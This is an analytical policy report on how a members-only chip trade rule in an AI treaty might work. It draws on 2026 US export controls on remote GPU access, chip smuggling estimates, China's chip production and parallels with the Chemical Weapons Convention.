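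Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deals "contestable". Many companies had taken the earlier advisory opinions to mean that renting was lawful, and BIS is now inviting companies to report themselves if they broke the 2023 control as BIS interprets it.

### Checking the customers' customers

A chip seller usually deals with a data centre, not the companies that rent from it. Under the new rule, the seller must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must establish whether people or companies in embargoed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. BIS added this requirement so that restricted companies could not escape the restrictions through restructurings or spin-offs.

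"Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Under the CWC, the exporter of a Schedule 3 chemical instead relies on a promise from the importing government, given in a certificate, and does not have to look up every buyer of plastic made from the chemical.

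According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control also covers an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. A seller in California may therefore need to find out what an Irish firm in a Finnish data centre does for its own clients. Sellers could plausibly check a few large tenants, but a cloud provider would struggle to check thousands of customers, some of whom resell their capacity.

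The new control also covers foreign products that contain the American chips. US export law ordinarily does not apply to foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts. The new control suspends that exception, so a server that a Taiwanese company builds around Nvidia chips remains covered.

### Chips that are already installed

A members-only rule on sales does not affect chips that have already been sold. The American rule partly addresses this by treating a change of use as a new transaction. If a Finnish data centre bought its chips for local banks and later rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS regards the change as an "in-country transfer" that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Whoever owns or operates the data centre at the time must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

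Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use will require one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) sets out what the warning must contain.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

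The threat works because data centres need new chips every few years. An operator in Malaysia that ignores BIS can keep renting out its current chips, but it risks losing its supply of the next generation. The threat is weaker against an operator that has all the chips it wants or can replace them with Chinese ones. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status for the country under American export rules.

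### Five more countries and the Emirates

Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. By Legal 500's count, this raises the number of countries with such a requirement from about 40 to about 45, and BIS can add more. When BIS decides on applications, it will consider how well the country cooperates and how good its own export controls are, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026).

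A supplier needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the product, its TPP, the quantity and the parties involved. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor could not. The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so the data centre control would still apply if Microsoft rented more than 12 million TPP there to restricted companies.

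The November rule has separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 the Commerce Department made it possible for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*), and the rule keeps most of this favourable treatment. Most shipments of advanced chips to the Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes it will grant one. No licence is needed if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved entities. Even an approved Emirati data centre is subject to the 12 million limit.

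These arrangements take into account both the country and the customer. A treaty that relied on membership alone could consider only the country. If Malaysia joined, its companies would be entitled to buy, and other members would have to use inspections or conditions on the sale to address the risk of diversion.

### Foreign factories and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent American chips might design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. BIS already presumed that advanced logic chips from such factories were controlled data-centre chips unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The November rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in an embargoed country, one of the five newly added countries, or certain others.

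It also requires a licence, wherever the chips are going, if BIS has neither "approved" nor "authorized" the designer. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. A treaty would need an equivalent provision. Otherwise, a non-party could have chips of its own design made in a member's factory.

Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, so most of the repeal changes nothing in practice.

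### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 with exports in mind, and BIS had advised companies that computing services were not exports. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control foreign adversaries' use of American technology through the cloud. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law.

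The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It also needs the Senate's approval, and it had not become law as of 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If it has not become law when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

The annual defence bill was the obvious way to pass the Remote Access Security Act in the remaining weeks. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed in early December to attach three other chip measures to the bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act.

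The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without the statute. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government disagreed internally about whether to issue the rule. A company that lost business could argue in court that BIS had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act. Its case would probably be strongest against the provisions on changes of use, where nothing crosses a border and the chips stay with the same owner.

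Other governments would face the same problem under a treaty. A state whose export law covers only goods, software and technical documents would have to pass a new law before it could restrict cloud rentals. Some would probably be slow to do so, since 43 CWC members had no complete or partial trade prohibitions on record in 2024. Cloud customers can also move to a lax jurisdiction much faster than chemical buyers can.

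### Access to finished models

A company or person in a non-party may not need chips at all, because they can use a model that somebody else has trained, through a website or from their own software. BIS has historically treated this kind of use like the use of computing capacity. According to Wiley, the agency concluded in its opinions that no export took place when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

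The Commerce Department nevertheless tried to restrict such access on 12 June 2026, when it sent a directive to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, limiting foreign nationals' access to two of them. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the directive on 30 June.

To exclude foreigners reliably, a company must know which of its users are foreign, but an online service usually has only an email address, a payment card and an approximate location. None of these establishes citizenship. A French student in Boston, for example, has an American location. Business customers are harder to check, because the account belongs to a company whose employees may be citizens of dozens of countries, and some of those employees use the model through another firm's product. The only sure way to comply at short notice was therefore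 to withdraw the models from everyone.

This was a single case, and Anthropic had no time to prepare. Under a treaty, developers might have a year or more to set up identity checks like those banks use. But they would have to check every user to exclude a few. With 190 members, almost everyone who showed a passport would be eligible to use the model, and the people the rule was meant to stop could borrow an eligible user's account. For companies, a parent test would be much more practical, since a developer can look up who owns a large customer.

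### Why querying a model is different from renting chips

Training a large model takes far more computing than answering a question with one. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it produces. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second on one H100 at the rate assumed earlier. A training run of 10²⁴ operations uses as much computing as five billion such answers. A limit set in chips can therefore single out companies that train large models, but not a person who asks a model a question.

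Renting chips also gives a customer more control than querying a hosted model does. The renter chooses what to run on the chips and keeps any model it trains, which it can copy, modify and use for years after the rental ends. A customer who queries a model receives only its answers, and the developer can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close the account. If a state left the treaty, members could cut off its access to hosted models the same day, but they would have no control over models that its companies had already trained on rented chips and taken home.

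Even a few answers from a sufficiently capable model can do harm. A user who wants help breaking into a power company's network, for example, needs very little computing. For this danger, it is more sensible to base the threshold on what the model can do. Malicious users in member states pose the same danger, so restricting access by membership would be a poor substitute for safeguards on the model itself.

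An outsider can also use queries to train its own model. It can collect millions of answers from a strong model and train a weaker one to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The outsider then gets some of the benefit of a training run it could not have carried out. Developers can look for customers who send questions on that scale, so a treaty could require developers to check who owns very large accounts without checking ordinary users.

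The November rule does not fully separate the two kinds of access, because it also counts computing that a customer uses to provide models to restricted companies. Suppose a French company runs its chatbot on 10,000 H100s in Finland, and Chinese firms send 3% of the questions. If only their share of the computing counts, they use 300 chips and the supplier needs no licence, but if every chip that might answer them counts, the total is 13 times the limit. A treaty that counted only the restricted firms' share would be fairer to ordinary commerce, but its inspectors would need usage records.

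A treaty that restricted chips in order to restrict powerful models would also have to cover the models' weights, the files of trained parameters. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but the November rule removed that control. A company may therefore need a licence to supply a data centre that rents 758 H100s to a Chinese firm, but the rule contains no general licence requirement for sending that firm the weights of a model trained in the United States. The treaty could not restrict models whose weights had already been published, since anyone can download those and run them on whatever chips they have.

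## Whether losing access to chips would make states join

The joining rule from the chemical case also works for chips. A state joins if s × V × (1 − r) > C, where s is now the members' share of the world's supply of advanced AI chips, V is what access to chips is worth to the state, r is the fraction of the lost supply the state could replace, and C is the net cost of joining.

If the United States and its allies were members, s would be close to 1. A chip's computing power in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by an H100's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 880,000. Google's chips widen the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments by their supplier, Broadcom, at about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.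 The examples below therefore set s at 0.95, but a treaty without the United States could withhold very little.

### States that buy all their chips abroad

Most states have few AI chips to lose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which cloud companies rent out computing, and 30 of those offered the kind of processor that AI needs. The count leaves out private data centres, but V is probably small for the other 150 or so states. C is small for them too, because they have no large data centres to inspect. Like the small islands that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention late, they would probably respond more to help with drafting the necessary laws than to the threat of losing chips.

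V is much larger for a state that is building an AI industry on imported chips. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that do not yet regulate frontier AI effectively and might resent limits on their access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100 for such a state, r is 0.1 and C is 30. The state would lose 85.5 (0.95 × 100 × 0.9) by staying out, which is more than C, so it would join.

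A state like this might also make some concessions for assured access. When Anthropic withdrew two models after the American directive of June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that small and middle powers should negotiate guarantees of access. An AI treaty could provide such a guarantee, but only if it gave members a right to buy. A rule that only permits members to sell to one another, like the CWC's, would leave the supplier free to refuse.

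The threat of losing chips is weaker if China stays outside the treaty and sells to other non-parties. A small state that wanted 5,000 H100-equivalents would need 0.6% of Huawei's output for 2026. Beijing could spare that many chips for a friendly government, even though Huawei cannot meet demand at home. A Gulf state that wanted 500,000 would need more than half of Huawei's output and would almost certainly not get it. In the example above, the state stays out once it can replace about 68% of the lost supply, and only a small buyer could hope to do that.

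### Doing without the best models

An excluded state might decide not to train models at all and use open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski report how it did in cyber-attack tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes:

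- On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.
- K3 completed that attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten.
- On 41 recent flaws in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20.

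The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from those models. Still, at least on this kind of task, K3 gives an excluded state much of the capability it would otherwise have to get by renting or training a model.

The computing needed to train a model of a given ability also falls each year, to about a third of the previous year's level by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Prices for using models have fallen faster. Gomes cites a more than 280-fold drop between November 2022 and October 2024 for models at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Part of that drop comes from competition and cheaper hardware, so the computing needed has fallen less than prices have. V therefore shrinks over time for a state content with last year's abilities.

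But running a downloaded model takes chips. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Wide use takes far more chips. Suppose a million office workers each have an AI agent that writes a million tokens a day, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. At the rate assumed in earlier sections, each agent would occupy an H100 for 500 seconds a day, so running all million agents would take about 5,800 H100s working around the clock. In practice the number would be higher, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them.

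RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that China's models may match America's, but the country with more chips can run many more AI workers. Open-weight models therefore let a state avoid the cost of training, but it may need more and more chips to run them.

The supply of such models is not guaranteed either. Many of the best now come from Chinese companies, so if China joined a treaty that restricted the publication of weights, non-parties would have to make do with the models they had already downloaded.

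### Whether a stockpile would help

Belfield expects a stockpile to become uncompetitive, but how quickly depends on what it is compared with. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. At that rate, a stockpile that never grew would shrink, relative to the leading systems, to about one-sixteenth of its initial size in three years.

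More recent data from Epoch AI show a faster rate for the largest sites. The record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. After three years at that rate, a frozen stock of chips would be about one thirty-fifth as large, relative to the largest data centre, as it was at the start. The computing power of all new chips sold worldwide has grown more slowly, by an estimated 2.5 times a year since 2024 according to Epoch AI, and that growth may be slowing further. The largest site is the better measure for a state that wants to train frontier models, because it indicates how much computing power its rivals can put into one training run.

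In an earlier example, a non-party bought 300,000 H100s before a ban. That stockpile would be about a quarter of the size of today's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the size of the largest data centre keeps growing at the current rate, the stockpile would be less than 1% of that size after three years.

Old chips may fall behind even faster at running AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is higher because it also counts memory and the connections between chips.

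The joining rule can be used to estimate how long a stockpile might delay a state's decision to join. Suppose a state buys enough chips before the ban to meet all its needs, and those needs then grow 2.5 times a year. The stockpile covers 40% of them after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. With V and s as before, joining becomes the better choice after about five months if C is 30, and after about two years if C is 80. A state whose needs did not grow, such as one that used its chips only to read medical scans, could stay outside the treaty until the chips wore out.

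Before American controls on high-bandwidth memory, a vital chip component, took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it from abroad, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026, after about two years. Stockpiled memory also goes out of date. Most of the Samsung memory in the stockpile is an older type that does not fit Huawei's newest chip, so Huawei will probably use what is left in its 2025 model.

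Buyers may also rush to stock up before restrictions take effect. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% on a year earlier, as the start date of the AI Diffusion Rule approached. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the machines were meant for Malaysian data centres or would be smuggled on to China.

On the whole, Belfield is right that a stockpile of chips would not let a state with growing needs stay out of the treaty for long. But holding out for a couple of years might be enough if the state expected the treaty to collapse in that time.

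### States that host data centres for foreign customers

A host state earns money by filling data centres with imported chips and renting out the computing power to companies abroad. Staying outside the treaty would cut off its supply of new chips, but joining could also lose it business, since a rule on remote access would stop it from serving customers in states that had not joined.

Suppose access to chips is worth 100 to a host, r is 0.2 and the ordinary burdens of membership are 10. The host loses 76 by staying out (0.95 × 100 × 0.8). If customers in non-parties provide 40 of the 100, it loses 50 by joining (40 + 10), so it joins. If they provide 70, it loses 80 by joining, so it stays out. A treaty could lead such a host to join by forbidding members' companies to rent from data centres in non-parties, much as the CWC forbids members to import Schedule 2 chemicals from non-parties.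 The host would then lose most of its customers in member states by staying out.

Malaysia is the best-known case. Fortune (2025) reports that in June 2025 its government said it was verifying a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had travelled there to train AI models on Nvidia chips and take the models home. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The announcement came days before BIS required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia. The timing suggests that a host country will accept more oversight when its chip supply is at risk, although a government short of electricity might want the same information anyway.

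How much of a host's business comes from outsiders is often unclear, and some of the chips may leave the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because mismatches in trade records are common, as the OPCW's figures for chemicals show.

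### How many chips smugglers deliver

Smuggling raises r, because a state that can obtain chips illegally loses less by being excluded. The estimates below cover only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
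| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Washington think tank CNAS based its estimate on press reports about sellers and its own search of three Chinese online marketplaces. The search found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considered the sellers' figures unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the estimate into 2025.

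Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total down for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales and allowed for deals that bypassed them, which gave 700,000. It reached the figure of 660,000 by combining the two distributions, with more weight on the one based on diverted chips.

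The weakest assumption is that investigators and reporters notice about a quarter of diversion, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 282,000 reached China, the total would be about 350,000 if they made up 80% of the trade, or 2.8 million if they made up 10%. The three estimates are also less independent than they seem, because Epoch AI's count of sellers reuses part of the CNAS model.

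Several enforcement cases involve large sums, though some remain allegations:

- In March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer. FDD (2026), a research institute in Washington, reports that the indictment accuses him and two others of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, it explicitly traces $510 million of them to China.
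- In the same month the authorities arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.
- By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, Gomes notes.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Epoch AI cites reporting that about 50,000 of its chips were missing from its data centres. Nobody has shown that all of them went to China.

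Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of the AI computing power in China, but only 3% of the world's. They can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Smuggling would therefore reduce the harm of exclusion for a large state, but it would not come close to replacing open trade, because the state would get only some of the chips it wanted, and at a high price.

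### China

China has much more to gain from access to chips than a small buyer does, but it can also replace more of the chips it would lose. Epoch AI calculates from customs records that about 10% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China made itself, while 72% has ended up in the United States.

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100.

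The main shortage is memory. Epoch AI built its estimate by adding up Huawei's likely sources:

| Memory | Huawei chips it could supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory, which Chinese makers could supply | 750,000 |
| Foreign memory from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled foreign memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the total therefore depends on foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, is more optimistic about processor production, calculating that SMIC could make tens of millions a year if it gave Huawei all of its advanced capacity. But SMIC has other customers, and more processors would not help much unless memory production grew as well.

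Chinese chips are a better substitute for running models than for training them. Running a model often depends more than training does on how fast a chip reads its memory, and Huawei's 950DT may offer about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. For training, RAND estimates that China would need about 300,000 of Huawei's earlier 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that they would use more electricity and be harder to engineer into a working system. Epoch AI puts Huawei's largest known data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

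China looks like a state that should join, judging only by the left side of the joining rule. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so three million H200s would have more than three times the total TPP of Huawei's output for 2026.

But C is very large. China would have to admit inspectors to the data centres of the world's second-largest AI industry and, under the strictest draft treaties, stop its most advanced work. It would also come to rely on chips that the United States could cut off again, and its behaviour suggests that it takes this risk seriously. Chinese customers had bought nearly $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before Washington restricted them in April 2025. When Washington lifted the restriction in July, Beijing restricted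 H20 imports itself. Beijing may have been holding out for better chips, since the H20 is weak, but it was at least willing to give up a large legal supply to build its own industry.

China has also been under American chip controls since October 2022 without changing its AI policy to get them lifted. This doesn't fully test a members-only rule, because the controls never offered China chips in return for joining an agreement. Belfield points out that his agreement would. The treaty would therefore influence China mainly by offering new supply, since another threat to withhold the best chips would change little.

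Restraining its main rival could be a stronger motive for China to join than keeping access to chips. If the United States would limit its own AI development only if China did the same, China could secure that limit by joining. C would then fall, perhaps below zero, and China might join without any trade rule. Similarly, India and Pakistan promised each other to give up chemical weapons before they ratified the convention.

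### Whether denial speeds up rival production

Refusing to sell chips may encourage the excluded state to build better ones. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's, and they find faults in its hardware and software. Huawei fixes those faults, which makes its chips more attractive to other developers. Epoch AI calls this a possible "flywheel". Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others.

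China is still far from replacing Nvidia's chips with its own, and its developers choose Nvidia when they can. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

Supporters of export controls reply that China will back its own chipmakers whatever the United States sells. IFP, an American think tank, expects the Chinese government to require some buyers to use domestic chips and to keep foreign ones out of critical infrastructure. IFP also argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American sales would add to China's computing power without displacing Huawei's sales. It estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026.

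The reply is convincing about the next few years, because Huawei lacks memory and advanced manufacturing equipment, and extra customers would not supply either. Beijing's restriction on the H20 is also consistent with it. The reply is less convincing about software, which improves with use. It also weakens the case for using a members-only rule to recruit China, because the offer of American chips is worth less to Beijing if it wants its own industry whether or not it can buy them.

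Chinese production could also eventually give other states less reason to join. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory chips. That is between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia will ship in 2026, though Nvidia would still be far ahead by 2030. China could supply many small states with all the computing they wanted and keep most of its output.

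### Whether suppliers would keep refusing

A state will not join to avoid a ban that it expects the members to drop. If it thinks the chance that the ban will last is p, its expected loss is p × s × V × (1 − r). In the first example, the importing state's expected loss is 85.5 if the ban is certain to last. With a C of 30, it still joins if p is above about 35%, but if C were 60, p would have to be above about 70%.

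Nuclear exporters once made an exception for a large customer, India. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting states then formed an informal group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to sell nuclear goods to states without recognised nuclear-weapon status only if those states put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and refused to open its military sites. It went without most foreign nuclear supplies for decades and tested weapons again in 1998.

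In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules after the United States urged it to. India promised to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civil ones to inspection and continue its pause in nuclear testing. It did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or give up its weapons. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, objected. Any of them could have blocked the exemption, because the group decides by consensus, but they eventually gave way. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner, and Russian, French and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. China later agreed to build more reactors for Pakistan, which was also outside the treaty, and said that an older agreement covered them.

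In return, inspectors gained access to more of India's civil programme. But India had held out for 34 years after its first test and obtained the trade without joining. Other large states could conclude that suppliers will eventually trade with them too, even if they don't join. India would be an obvious candidate for an exemption from a chip rule, because it is a large market and American companies want to build data centres there.

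American chip policy has changed much faster. The US government restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the company was restarting production of the more powerful H200 for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In November the government tightened its rules on rented computing. A foreign government looking at this record could reasonably wait a year before making any permanent commitment.

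Chip exporters also have far more to lose than chemical exporters did. The American chemical industry's highest estimate of the trade affected by the Schedule 2 ban was $600 million a year. Before the 2025 restriction, sales of the H20, just one weakened chip for one country, were about 30 times that. Barrett's warning about credibility therefore applies even more strongly to chips.

A treaty could make reversal harder. The Schedule 2 ban is part of the CWC's text, so no single government can lawfully grant an exemption, and the ban has lasted for more than 26 years. An informal group like the Nuclear Suppliers Group can change its policy at one meeting. But the United States could still stop complying with a treaty or withdraw from it, and since most of the supply depends on American companies, the other members could not keep up the ban without the United States.

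### Which states would join

The rule would put the most pressure on states that want a large AI industry, have to import the chips and have no strong security reason to stay out. The Gulf monarchies fit this description, but they would face that pressure only if Washington stopped supplying them with chips on separate terms. Malaysia and Singapore would probably join as well if most of their data centres' customers were in member states. For a country whose data centres relied heavily on Chinese customers, the decision would depend on whether China joined.

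States with very few AI chips would join for other reasons, or because they received help with the paperwork. North Korea, Iran and Russia already face American restrictions on advanced chips, and each highly values military independence, so being denied chips under the treaty would add little pressure to join. India might prefer to wait for an exemption. China would be unlikely to join for the chips alone, but might join in exchange for American restraint.

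The rule also could not make the United States join. American companies depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but neither government is likely to cut off its main ally to enforce a treaty that ally has rejected. As in Barrett's model, the first members need a reason of their own to join, and here they would have to include the United States, because it controls most of the supply.

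## How a treaty rule would fit with existing export controls

The United States already uses export licences to control where many of the world's advanced AI chips may go. A members-only rule would add a ban on sales to non-parties, but it would not settle whether one member could still refuse chips to another. The CWC's members have disagreed over the same question for chemicals since before the treaty took effect.

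### Article XI and the Australia Group

Article XI of the CWC bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". It also bars them from using the convention to justify measures that it neither provides for nor permits, and requires them to review their existing trade rules to bring them into line with the convention's purpose.

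The word "incompatible" can be read in opposite ways. If the convention's own trade rules are complete, any further restriction on a member's peaceful trade is incompatible with it. But Article I forbids members to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons, so a government that refuses a sale because it distrusts the buyer can claim to be carrying out the convention. Zanders and French note that the text does not specify how members should meet the Article I duty.

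The Australia Group is an informal group of states that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. It formed in 1985, after it became clear that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran and had built its production mostly with supplies from Western companies. Participants agree on lists of goods and require export licences for them under their own laws. The lists include chemicals that are not on the CWC's schedules, such as hydrogen fluoride, a sarin ingredient that oil refineries also use. They also cover equipment, such as corrosion-resistant reactor vessels. In principle, the controls apply equally to exports to CWC members and non-parties.

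Developing countries objected that the convention already had export rules for the riskiest chemicals, so members needed no other export controls among themselves. They had accepted inspections and paid their contributions partly in return for trade. When Iran ratified in November 1997, it declared that exclusive and non-transparent control regimes should disband, and it listed restrictions incompatible with the treaty as a possible reason to withdraw. The Central African governments that had signed largely for the trade also had strong reservations about the Australia Group.

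The Group's participants replied that their controls served the treaty by keeping ingredients away from weapons programmes, and that a licence requirement is not a ban. In August 1992 Australia, speaking for the Group, told the treaty's negotiators that participants would review their controls, aiming to remove them for treaty members in full compliance. But Australia gave no date and did not say who would judge compliance, and more than 30 years later the Group still has its control lists.

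The convention's members never resolved the legal question. In 2011 they agreed on a framework for carrying out Article XI, which dealt mostly with training, scientific exchange and other cooperation and did not require the Australia Group to end its controls. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, names India and Mexico among the states that were once sceptical of such groups but later joined at least one. Both now belong to the Australia Group, while Iran is still not a member.

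Syria's record supports the Group's position. The CWC's members took ten years to recommend limits on supplies to Syria, but governments with their own controls could refuse sales throughout that time. The developing countries' position also had some support, since Zanders and French thought that disappointment over trade might partly explain why some signatories were slow to ratify. Nearly all of them eventually ratified, so the extra controls cannot have deterred many states. Such controls might deter more states from joining an AI treaty, because access to chips would be the main material benefit it offered.

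### American chip controls since 2022

BIS issued its first broad controls on exporting AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022) explains how they differed from most earlier export controls. Since the Cold War, the United States had mainly worked with other suppliers to control weapons and the goods needed to make them. The new rules were unilateral, targeted one country and covered essentially commercial goods several steps away from any weapon.

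Officials justified the rules by pointing to China's weapons programmes and human rights abuses. Shortly before, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". An AI treaty could deal with many dangers from Chinese AI without serving this broader aim.

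The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and connection speed to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one for performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960 but the same density. The density test therefore stops buyers from getting around the TPP limit by ordering more, smaller chips.

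The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Egypt, to stop chips from reaching China through them. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS would presume approval for most of the newly covered countries, and denial for China and other countries under an arms embargo. Three more interim rules, including the AI Diffusion Rule, followed in December 2024 and January 2025, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) recounts.

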